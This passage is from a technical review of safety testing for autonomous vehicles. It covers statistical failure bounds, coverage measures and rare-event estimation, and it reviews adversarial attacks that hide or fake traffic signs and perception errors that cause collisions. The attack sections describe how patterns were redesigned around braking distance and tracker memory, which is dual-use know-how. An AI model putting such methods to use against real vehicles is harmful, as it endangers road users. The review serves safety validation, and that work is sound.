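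Chance events during a drive further multiply the number of drives needed to find a failure. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) considers failures that need both a rare starting condition and a rare course of events afterwards. If 1% of signs are dangerous and the car fails on 1% of approaches to a dangerous sign, random search needs 10,000 drives on average to find one failure.

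An adversary could need fewer attempts than any of these numbers. Suppose the score improves whenever one more of the five parameters enters the dangerous fifth of its range. An adversary can then find the parameters one at a time, averaging five attempts each, and needs about 25 attempts instead of 3,125. An adversary who finds all five values online needs only one attempt.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that when the outcome is partly random, an adversary finds a failure fastest by repeatedly trying the single most dangerous condition. If a sign causes a failure on 30% of approaches, this takes 3.3 attempts on average, however few such signs there are.

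Experiments at DeepMind were an early demonstration of how differently two search strategies can perform. Some trained agents drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and others had to keep a simulated human body standing. Random testing drew each starting condition (the shape of the track or the initial pose) from the task's normal distribution. The guided adversary drew from the same distribution but ran only the conditions that a neural network rated most dangerous. The finished agents failed too rarely to train this network, so it learned from failures earlier in their training, when they were weaker. The table gives the median over five agents.

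| Task | Episodes to first failure, random | Episodes to first failure, guided |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

A tester who ran a typical standing agent through 30,000 random episodes would have had a 76% chance of seeing no failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the conditions that had caused failures during training. This often worked better than random testing, but it found no failures in one of the five standing agents, which had learned to handle the poses that made it fall in training but still fell from others. A carmaker that retests only its known failures could miss others in the same way.

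### What failure-free random trials prove

Random trials are slow, but they support a precise claim. If a planner fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, where 3 is ln(1/0.05), rounded. After 100 such trials the bound is 2.95%, because a planner that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, or 125 days at an hour each. Since the trials are independent, a hundred computers could finish them in 30 hours. For a failure probability of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calls for three billion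 evaluations.

The bound depends heavily on the formula used. Corso and colleagues give one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. Under it, the chance that p is at least p₀ after n failure-free trials is at most 2·exp(−2np₀²). This is valid but very loose for rare failures. With 100 trials, it gives an upper bound of 13.6% instead of 3%, and a bound of 0.1% would take 1.8 million trials instead of 3,000.

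This assumes that the tester draws the trials independently from the distribution that the claim is about, and fixes their number in advance. A tester who adds trials after a failure, hoping to lower the observed failure rate, no longer has 95% confidence. Confidence sequences, which *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses, let the tester look at the results and stop at any time, but they require somewhat more trials.

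If a tester can prove that a program never fails outside a region of inputs whose total probability is w, only that region needs sampling, and the number of trials falls by a factor of 1/w. If w is one in a thousand, three billion evaluations become three million. Nobody can yet produce such a partial proof for a learned planner with a large network and rendered street scenes as input.

### Why a guided search does not earn this bound

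A guided search picks each trial based on the results of earlier trials. The trials are therefore neither independent nor representative of any distribution fixed beforehand, so the formula doesn't apply.

Suppose a stop sign is dangerous only at tilts between 2° and 4°, out of a range of 30°. A hundred uniformly random trials would miss that interval about one time in a thousand. Suppose instead that a Bayesian optimiser gets a few low scores near 15° and runs 95 of its 100 trials between 8° and 20°. If the other five fall at random in the rest of the range, all five will miss the dangerous interval 55% of the time. A tester who then applied the 3/n rule would report a failure probability of at most 3%, even though 6.7% of the range is dangerous.

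The error can also go the other way. If the search was good at predicting where failures lie, its 100 trials are stronger evidence than 100 random ones, as the DeepMind results suggest. We can't tell from the number of trials which case applies. In MITRE's experiment, the 3% bound would apply to the first 100 drives if the team drew those signs at random from its threat model. The 150 guided drives add evidence, but nobody can express that evidence as a percentage. Running the same search on a planner with a known weakness would help, because it would show how often the search finds that weakness.

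Some current work still infers that a system is safe because a search found no failure. Sitorus and colleagues, for example, write that a system counts as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. Later in the same paper, they say more accurately that falsification is not a formal proof of correctness.

### Measuring how much of the space a search has covered

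Corso and colleagues describe three kinds of coverage. Probabilistic coverage means showing with high confidence that the failure probability is below a limit, as the 3/n rule does. The other two measure how thoroughly the tests fill a space and don't require probabilities.

Disturbance-space coverage concerns the inputs. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. If a tester has tried tilts of 0°, 15°, 20° and 30°, the largest gap runs from 0° to 15°, so the dispersion is 7.5°. A milder version averages over a grid of n points with spacing δ:

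C = 1 − (1/δ) · Σ min(dⱼ, δ) / n,

where dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. With a grid point every 5°, the four tests score 57%. With one every 10°, the same four tests score 88%. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the tester also reports the grid.

Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread, as the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. In the example of the misled optimiser, 95% of the tests fell in 40% of the range, so the discrepancy is at least 0.55 and the coverage at most 45%. The low score rightly indicates a problem in that case, but an optimiser that had correctly concentrated on the dangerous tilts would score just as badly, so the measure is of little use for judging how well a search finds failures.

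State-space coverage measures which positions, speeds and distances to other vehicles occurred during the test drives. It suits long drives, where the space of disturbances is enormous. But many states are unreachable. For example, no disturbance will get a car to 60 mph within one metre of pulling away from the kerb. A tester who waited for full coverage might therefore never stop. Corso and colleagues describe tracking how much coverage each new test adds and stopping when the gain becomes negligible. However, the gain can also become negligible because the search keeps producing similar drives.

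Testing inputs at intervals can prove that no failure lies between them only if we know how much the car's behavior can change from one test to the next. Suppose a tester tilts a stop sign to every multiple of 5°, and the car always stops at least 0.5 m before the line. If the stopping point never shifts by more than 0.2 m per degree of tilt, no tilt in between can make the car overrun, because every tilt is within 2.5° of a test. With a learned detector, nobody can guarantee that limit, because a tiny change in the image can make the detector miss the sign.

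Li, Sifakis and colleagues found a similar problem with whole autopilots. Coverage criteria rest on the assumption that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested sometimes failed when started partway through a manoeuvre they had completed, and sometimes failed tests that were easier than ones they had passed. A passed test is therefore weak evidence that such an autopilot would pass even the most similar tests.

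### Part-X: estimating what the search missed

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to estimate how much of the space still contains failures and to show where they are. It uses robustness scores, which are negative when the system violates the safety property.

1. Simulate some conditions in a region and fit a Gaussian process to that region alone.
2. Add simulations where the expected improvement is largest.
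3. Use the Gaussian process to estimate how low and how high the score could plausibly go in the region. If even the low estimate is above zero, label the region safe. If even the high estimate is below zero, label it unsafe.
4. Split each undecided region and repeat, until the budget runs out or every region has a label or is too small to split.

Part-X also keeps sampling the regions it has labelled, and reopens a region if new results cast doubt on its label. It fits a separate model to each region, so it can handle sudden jumps in the score that a single Gaussian process would smooth over.

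The team tested Part-X on a simplified model of an F-16's ground-avoidance system. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Some combinations lead to a crash from a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, but none do from 2,400 feet. The team ran Part-X 50 times at each altitude, with at most 5,000 simulations per run.

| Starting altitude | Runs that found a crash | Estimated share of the space that fails | 95% range |
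|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 0.069% | 0.067–0.070% |
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 of 50 | 0.00049% | 0–0.0012% |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0.00033% | 0–0.00093% |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 0.00031% | 0–0.00088% |
| 2,400 ft | 0 of 50 | 0% | none given |

At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a crash in four of 50 runs, which is impressive because 250,000 uniformly random simulations found none. But the other 46 runs missed a failure that exists. The estimates don't settle whether a crash is possible either, because they are almost the same at 2,338.4 feet, where crashes are possible, and at 2,338.5 feet, where neither method found any. Pedrielli and colleagues call a range that includes zero inconclusive and leave it to the engineer to accept the risk or continue sampling, starting with the regions most likely to fail.

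The estimates are small partly because Part-X relies on its surrogate. The 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.06% after 5,000 random trials without a failure, about 180 times the estimate at 2,338.4 feet. Part-X can give a smaller figure only by assuming that the score varies smoothly within each region and that the Gaussian process has the right settings. Its error guarantee also adapts a theorem about random samples, but Part-X chooses many of its points by expected improvement. I would therefore not rely on the exact percentages.

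Applying Part-X to a doctored sign would be harder. It assumes that the same condition always gives the same score, but two approaches to one sign can end differently. Also, 5,000 simulations at an hour each would take almost seven months. A less demanding use is to run the partitioning on tests from an earlier search. Applied to MITRE's 250 drives, it could show, with no new simulations, which ranges of tilt and pattern strength remain undecided.

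### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test than in reality and then corrects for it with the same p/q weights that Gen gives its traces. Here p is the natural distribution of disturbances, and q is the proposal distribution from which the tester draws them instead:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the drives that fail.

Suppose low sun shines from behind the sign on 0.1% of approaches, and the car runs the line on 30% of those. The failure probability is 0.03%, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no failure. If the tester instead puts low sun in half the simulations, each low-sun drive gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 150 of the 500 low-sun drives fail, so the estimate is 150 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.03%, which matches the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 drives to collect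 as many failures.

The method goes wrong when the proposal rarely samples some of the failures. Suppose the car also fails on 0.1% of ordinary approaches, for a reason nobody thought of. The true probability is then about 0.13%, but there is a 61% chance that the 500 ordinary drives in the test contain no failure. If they contain none, the estimate stays near 0.03%, and the results show no sign of the error. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their natural likelihood, but a tester would already have to know the answer to construct it. For long drives, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a proposal that depends on the current state.

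An estimate that is right on average may still be far off after a limited number of simulations. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, provide a guarantee for a finite sample. They first explore with a Gaussian process to find a failure-prone region. Then they fix the proposal, which draws from that region with probability α and from the natural distribution otherwise, and take N fresh, independent samples from it. The mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β,

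P(failure) ≤ Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z̄ and V are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes. A guided search can thus contribute to a valid bound, provided that the tester uses it only to choose the proposal and leaves its trials out of the count.

If no failure occurs, the first two terms are zero, and the bound at 95% confidence with α at one half is about 17/N. That is nearly six times as large as the 3/n bound from plain random trials. The method helps when the proposal does produce failures, because their weighted outcomes then vary little. In a test on a simulated quadrotor, a million samples gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary random sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. The improvement was small, and the failure rate in this test was above 1%, which is not rare.

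Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) writes the failure probability as a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, in which each factor is the probability of reaching the next level from the previous one. For the stop sign, a tester could simulate 1,000 natural approaches and keep the 100 in which the car stopped closest to the line. The tester would then make small random changes to those 100 to produce 1,000 new approaches that are at least as close. The closest 100 of these define the next level, and the tester repeats the process until the car crosses the line. If that takes four levels with a probability of 0.1 each, the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

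The rarer the failure, the more simulations subset simulation saves over plain sampling. *SCARCE* (2026) compares 100/P simulations for plain sampling with N × |log₁₀ P| for subset simulation, where P is the failure probability and N is the number of samples per level. For a one-in-a-million failure and 1,000 samples per level, subset simulation needs 6,000 simulations and plain sampling needs 100 million.

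Those 6,000 simulations provide less information than 6,000 independent ones would, because each new approach is a variation on an old one. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) identifies this dependence as the method's drawback. The method also needs a graded score. Uesato and colleagues rejected it for their agents because they recorded only whether an agent had failed, which gives no intermediate levels. If a failure lies among conditions that otherwise look perfectly safe, the first selection can discard that whole region.

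### A low failure rate is not protection against an adversary

All these probabilities are averages over natural conditions, whereas an adversary looks for the worst condition within reach. An upper bound on the failure probability under the worst condition is also an upper bound on every average, but an average can be tiny even if the planner fails every time under some rare condition.

Warner and colleagues, for example, tested a commercial truck planner in 2,000 drives with random position errors and saw no collisions. By the 3/n rule, this bounds its collision probability under those errors at 0.15%. Yet adaptive stress testing made the same planner collide in almost every drive. Both results can be correct, since the first applies to a truck with an imperfect sensor and the second to a truck whose sensor data somebody controls.

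One could try to include adversaries in the average by assuming that they cause some fraction of cases. *SCARCE* raises the question of how often a chatbot commits a safety violation if a given share of its users are hostile. An assumed share of doctored signs would be as hard to justify as any other prior over an adversary's behaviour.

### How standards divide the problem

Vehicle standards separate accidental failures from attacks in much the same way. ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that work as specified but misjudge a situation, and requires the manufacturer to show that the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through its example of an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason. The acceptance criterion is that it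 must not do so more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If A is that rate per kilometre and α the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the required distance without a single unjustified braking is

−ln(α)/A.

The 3/n rule also applies here, with kilometres instead of trials. If humans caused one such collision per million kilometres, the test would take three million kilometres at 95% confidence. If the system brakes without justification, it fails the test, and the manufacturer may have to modify it and start over.

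The calculation assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. A doctored sign at a busy junction violates both assumptions, since every car with the same software may fail there. Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to shorten the test and find that each has gaps or substantial weaknesses. One of them relies on redundant channels, which is valid only if the channels have no failure in common. An adversary who designs a single pattern to fool two detectors creates a common failure.

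Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on vehicle cybersecurity. Countries that apply UN Regulation 155 also require a cybersecurity management system before they approve a vehicle. Under the ISO/SAE standard, manufacturers analyse possible threats and rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The number of attempts a search needs to find a failure could inform that rating, but a high number from one weak search would make an attack look harder than it is.

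ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a publicly available specification (a provisional ISO document), addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It covers errors that these components make without an attacker. A doctored stop sign is hard to classify because the immediate fault is a misread image, as in ISO 21448, but someone caused it deliberately, without breaking into the car.

### What practitioners use

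Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, consulted 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker. They said their company already uses techniques such as subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo (the method of small random changes described above) in tests that aim to cover a space of scenarios. They named the large number of parameters as the main limitation.

Five of the practitioners rated twelve open questions about testing. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5. The first was how an end-to-end design changes the testing strategy, and the second was how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. Song and colleagues screened 159 papers and found one that addressed the second question. That paper proposes sampling realistic variations of recorded scenarios. The practitioners considered it highly relevant, but they still had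 no agreed way to set a coverage target or to relate coverage to safety.

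## When does a detector error become an unsafe drive?

Before 2023, researchers who hid stop signs from detectors reported how many frames the detector missed the sign in, but rarely tested what the car would do. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested several of these attacks in complete simulated drives. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but no simulated car ran the stop sign. That finding is now mostly of historical interest, because attacks designed against the whole driving system do cause violations, and errors much smaller than a hidden sign can cause collisions.

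### Why the early attacks failed

In each simulated frame, the software used the sign's true position as the detection and deleted it at random, at the miss rate the team had measured from a printed sign at that distance. No detector ran on the simulated images. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers for steering and speed. The team tested five attack-detector pairings, using RP2 and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). It ran each pairing ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, which are common speeds on roads with stop signs.

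At 30 mph, the car has to brake by 15 m. Under the SIB attack, YOLO v3 still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. With a 9.6% chance of a miss in each frame, the chance that six given frames are all misses, which would make an Apollo-style tracker drop the sign, is less than one in a million. The attack worked better between 20 and 25 m, where the detector found the sign in only 38% of frames, but those misses only delayed the start of tracking, and the car was tracking the sign by the time it had to brake.

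The one-in-a-million figure relies on the simulation's assumption that each miss is independent of the one before. In real video, misses tend to cluster. If all the misses between 15 and 20 m fell in one approach out of ten, the tracker could lose the sign in that approach. Ten runs are also a small sample, since a car that ran the line on 26% of approaches would still have a 5% chance of stopping in all ten.

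The argument also assumes that a car keeps braking once it starts to brake. A planner that released the brakes whenever the tracker lost the sign could be vulnerable much closer to the line.

### Attacks that take braking distance into account

Wang, Luo and colleagues traced the failures to two features of how the attacks choose their patterns. When averaging over views of the sign, the earlier attacks drew every sign size in the image with equal probability. A car does not see all sizes equally often. If L is the sign's real height, D its distance and f the camera's focal length, its height in the image is

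s = f·L/D.

At constant speed, the car travels the same distance between frames, so the number of frames in which the sign appears at a size near s is proportional to 1/s².

Suppose a sign is 50 pixels high at 20 m, 100 pixels at 10 m and 200 pixels at 5 m. A car at constant speed takes twice as long to go from 20 to 10 m as from 10 to 5 m. But drawing sizes uniformly from 50 to 200 pixels gives the closer stretch twice the weight of the farther one. At 30 mph, a car that first detects the sign within 10 m can't stop in time anyway, so most of the sizes sampled for the attack are wasted.

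The first change was therefore to sample each size s with probability proportional to 1/s². The second was to optimise only for the distances that matter, which the team calls the system-critical range. This range runs from the distance at which the detector first detects an unaltered sign down to the car's minimum stopping distance.

Optimising a pattern for a narrower range of sign sizes helps the attacker because one pattern can't easily work at every distance. In a purely simulated test of RP2, a pattern optimised for signs of 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4–5 m but in only 1.0% at 15–20 m. A pattern optimised for 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 6.7% and 81.1% of frames at the same distances.

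The team printed the redesigned patterns, filmed them and repeated the simulated drives. The table gives the share of runs in which the car ran the line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | New sizes only | Critical range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
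| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The two changes together raised the violation rate by an average of about 70 percentage points across the six rows. The 10% rate in the fourth row also required adding a smoothing term to the attack, because the car always stopped without it.

Faster cars were easier to attack because they have to detect the sign from further away. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 m, roughly the stopping distance at 35 mph. Between 10 and 15 m it hid the sign in only 4% of frames, so a car at 25 mph, which needs about 10 m to stop, still had time to detect it.

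Ranking these attacks by the overall percentage of frames in which they hid the sign would have put them in the wrong order. The redesigned pattern hid the sign in 62.3% of frames and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph, while the original RP2 pattern hid it in 71.2% of frames and caused no violations.

The table omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph because the team counted only settings in which the car always stopped for an untouched sign. YOLO v2 detects an untouched sign in 31% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so at 30 mph the tracker would rarely get four detections in a row before the car had to brake. That is hard to reconcile with the team's first set of results, which lists no violations for an untouched sign at any of the three speeds.

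### Other trackers, brakes and targets

Even the original attacks were harmful under some settings. At 35 mph, reducing the maximum braking from 6.0 to 3.4 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m. Between 30 and 40 m, the original FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in at least 96% of frames.

With the gentler braking, the original attack made the car cross the line in 20% of runs when the tracker used Apollo's settings. The rate rose to 50% with the settings of Autoware.AI, another open driving system, which drops a sign after five missed detections instead of six. The original attack never succeeded with the harder braking. Over six combinations of tracker and brakes, it averaged an 18% violation rate, compared with 98% for the redesigned attack. The published comparison doesn't include an untouched sign under these settings, so it is unclear whether the attack caused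 all of the 18%.

The same team also tested a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. The original pattern led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. With YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, the original T-shirt caused a collision in every run. The early zeros therefore apply to certain stop-sign attacks on a car with a particular tracker and good brakes.

All of these attacks used the detector's internals, and all the drives were simulated. Neither condition holds for an adversary who puts a sign in front of a production car.

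### Attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested that case on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the work at the security conference NDSS in 2025. To avoid exposing the manufacturers, they list five possible models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without saying which four they tested.

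The team optimised RP2, SIB and FTE patterns against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and then showed the printed signs to the cars without knowing what software they ran. Two of the cars can recognise stop signs and three can recognise speed limits; one car does both. Testing six patterns against each of these five functions gave 30 combinations. The team ran each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in steady afternoon sunlight. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver would need it.

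In 28 of the 30 combinations the attack failed every time, and in the other two it worked every time. The average success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the three attacks reported an average of 51.6% when transferring patterns to other models. The successful patterns were an RP2 sign designed against Faster R-CNN and a SIB sign designed against YOLO v5. Both kept the same car from detecting a stop sign, and the team notified its manufacturer. FTE, which had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed on all four cars.

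The older average is based mostly on frames tested on research models, while the newer one is based on whole approaches by finished products. Three runs are also too few to establish a rate. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about once in 20 tries, and one that works 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row just as often. The car gets several chances to detect the sign on each approach, so Wang, Xie and colleagues think a few more runs would have changed little. But those chances share the same printed sign and much the same light, which makes them weaker evidence than separate runs on different days.

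The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands. Different models from the same brand may well use different cameras and software.

The study measured what the dashboard displayed, and none of the cars had to brake for a sign. It therefore shows that a sign can disappear from a production system's output, but not that the car would then drive through a junction without stopping.

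### Cars that remember signs

While investigating why most attacks failed, the team found a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past, however long that takes. A tracker, by contrast, usually drops an object within three seconds of its disappearance.

The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. For example, a speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot.

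Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single detection anywhere on the approach can defeat the attack. It also makes it easier to create a false sign, because the adversary only has to fool the detector once. But memory doesn't explain the results in the following table very well.

| Car | Function tested | Remembers signs | Hiding attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
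| Car 2 | Stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only one car was defeated by any attack, and it had a memory. The cars that resisted every attack included the only one without a memory. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that patterns designed against YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN never fooled the cars' own detectors. The team presents memory as one major factor and acknowledges that the closed software prevented a fuller analysis.

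### Scoring an attack on the whole system

Averaging an attack's success rate over frames can be badly misleading if the car remembers the signs it has detected. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half, so its average success rate is 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, the car recognises the sign in the first half and remembers it, so the true success rate is zero. If the attack is meant to create a false sign, the car recognises the false sign in the second half, so the true success rate is 100%.

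Wang, Xie and colleagues propose one score for each case. They divide the distance d from which the car can detect a sign into n equal bands, and write fᵢ for the attack's per-frame success rate in band i. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to do so. A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, and an appearing attack at only one:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

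SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

The exponent is the number of chances in each band, and the symbol ∏ means multiplying over all the bands.

At 30 mph, a car that sees a sign from 30 m and takes 0.22 seconds to memorise it has ten chances to do so before passing it. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each chance hides it for the whole approach 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear with 10% probability at each chance succeeds at least once 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time.

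Multiplying this way assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. If all ten were always the same, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the false sign would appear 10% of the time. The true rates probably lie in between. The formulas also treat the per-frame success rate as the probability that the attack succeeds over a whole chance, which may last many frames.

Speed has a large effect on the hiding score. At 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, the same car would have 60 chances to detect the object instead of the ten it has at 30 mph, and the hiding attack would succeed 0.2% of the time instead of 35%. The low success rate on the commercial cars may therefore be partly due to the low test speed, and an attack that fails at 5 mph could still work at 30 mph.

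The team used the new scores to reassess the published attacks, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average per-frame success | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, known detector | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, known detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, known detector | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, six unfamiliar detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The result depends heavily on the memorisation time, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows precisely. For the RP2 attack at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if memorisation takes a full second and about 2% if it takes half a second.

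SysHA also ignores braking distance. The SIB pattern in the table loses most of its score at close range. It hid the sign in over 99% of frames from 15 m outwards, but in only 57% between 5 and 10 m. A car at 30 mph needs 15 m to stop, so if it first recognised this sign at 10 m, it would overrun the line. SysHA would still count the attack as failed, because the car would display the sign on the dashboard.

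These figures also cast some doubt on the earlier simulated drives, because a failed reproduction of an attack can easily make a car look robust. In the 2023 study, which used sign images supplied by SIB's designers, YOLO v3 missed the altered sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 m. With a sign the team reproduced for the later study, the attack success rate at that distance was 99.2%. If the 2023 study had used the stronger sign, the tracker would probably have had no detections to work with before the car needed to brake.

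### False signs and false objects

The closest successor to these studies supports the idea that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones. Ma and colleagues tested their DiffSign posters on two commercial cars, using a false 5 km/h limit on one and a false "Children Crossing" sign on the other. They drove each car past every sign position ten times and cleared its memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

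In simulations of complete drives, a DiffSign poster imitating a stop sign made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs. Three older posters, including one made with SIB, never did. In road video, YOLO v3 recognised the SIB poster only from about 15 m, which left little time to affect the drive. Yet SIB's appearing attack scores 87.6% on SysAA against a known detector, because SysAA counts a false sign as a success even if it appears too late for the planner to react. To measure the effect on the drive, a score would have to count only the detections that come early enough.

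The asymmetry also affects which improvements to an attack are worthwhile. One published technique nests a small pattern inside a larger one so that a false sign works at both short and long range. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that it raised RP2's average per-frame success by 22%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100% because the simpler false sign already succeeded at some point on almost every approach.

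Trackers offer limited protection against false objects. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested four trackers in the CARLA simulator while a digital attack filled the camera images with false detections. No pixel changed by more than 8 on the scale of 255. One of their measures is multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / true objects,

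with each quantity added up over all frames. An identity switch means that the tracker confuses one object with another. In the worst case, with YOLO v3, the score fell to −773%, so the tracker made almost nine errors for every true object.

The attack took time to build up, with few false detections in the first frames. When the team used one fixed perturbation for all frames, the false objects were mostly birds with YOLO v3 and chairs with YOLO v4. A driving system that tracks only vehicles would discard many of these. The study measured tracking and included no planner, so it doesn't show whether a car would have braked or swerved.

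### Collisions with nearly perfect perception

The stop-sign drives show that a detector can miss a sign in most frames without causing a violation. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite case, a collision that happens even though the detector appears to perform very well. They call the errors that cause such a collision adversarial perception errors.

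The team did not alter any images. It changed the list of vehicles that the detector passes to the tracker, by removing a vehicle from some frames or shifting its position and orientation. Let y be the true scene over a whole drive, ŷ the scene as the system perceives it, and m(ŷ, y) a perception score that equals 1 when the two agree. Let r be a driving rule's margin, which is negative if the car breaks the rule. The search looks for

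the largest m(ŷ, y) such that r < 0.

In other words, it looks for the best-scoring perception that still leads to a crash.

For m, the team used the nuScenes detection score (NDS) and a variant that penalises the longest unbroken run of misses, because a tracker can bridge short gaps:

NDS-t = ½ · (NDS + 1 − longest run of misses as a share of the track).

Before attacking the system, the team made it robust to ordinary detector errors. They used a perception error model, which predicts from the true scene what errors a detector would make. The model is a small neural network trained on the output of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, on real drives from the nuScenes dataset. Given a vehicle's position, size and orientation, and how much of it other vehicles hide, the network predicts the probability that BEVFusion detects the vehicle and the likely error in its position.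 A simulator can draw errors from this model without rendering camera images or lidar data. The team adjusted the system's settings until 100 random draws in each scenario caused no collision.

The search for worse errors then had two stages. The first looks for a simple failure:

1. Hide one vehicle for the entire drive and check whether the car hits something.
2. If it does, keep the vehicle visible at first and find the latest moment at which hiding it still causes a collision.
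3. Bring the vehicle back as early as possible without avoiding the collision.

Steps 2 and 3 use bisection, which halves the range of possible times after each simulation. The result is a short interval in which a missing vehicle leads to a crash.

The second stage makes small random changes to raise the perception score. It restores some of the missing detections, adds slight errors in position and orientation, and keeps each change only if the score rises and the car still crashes. Starting with random changes would not work, because the system tolerates nearly all small errors and the search would have no failure to improve on.

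The table shows the results for five scenarios when the search maximised NDS.

| Scenario | Missed detections, stage 1 | Missed detections, stage 2 | Mean position error | Final NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 172 | 148 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 67 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 63 | 22 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 70 | 27 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
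| Left turn across traffic | 48 | 1 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, the car has to cross in front of oncoming traffic. The system detected the other vehicles 389 times and missed one once. The detections were off by an average of 6 cm in position and about 2° in orientation, but the car still had a collision. The tracker keeps a vehicle for a second after losing it, so the single miss can't be the whole cause, and the small shifts contributed too. In some of the attacks, the search moved a vehicle's apparent position a little further over successive frames, which gave the tracker a wrong estimate of where the vehicle was going.

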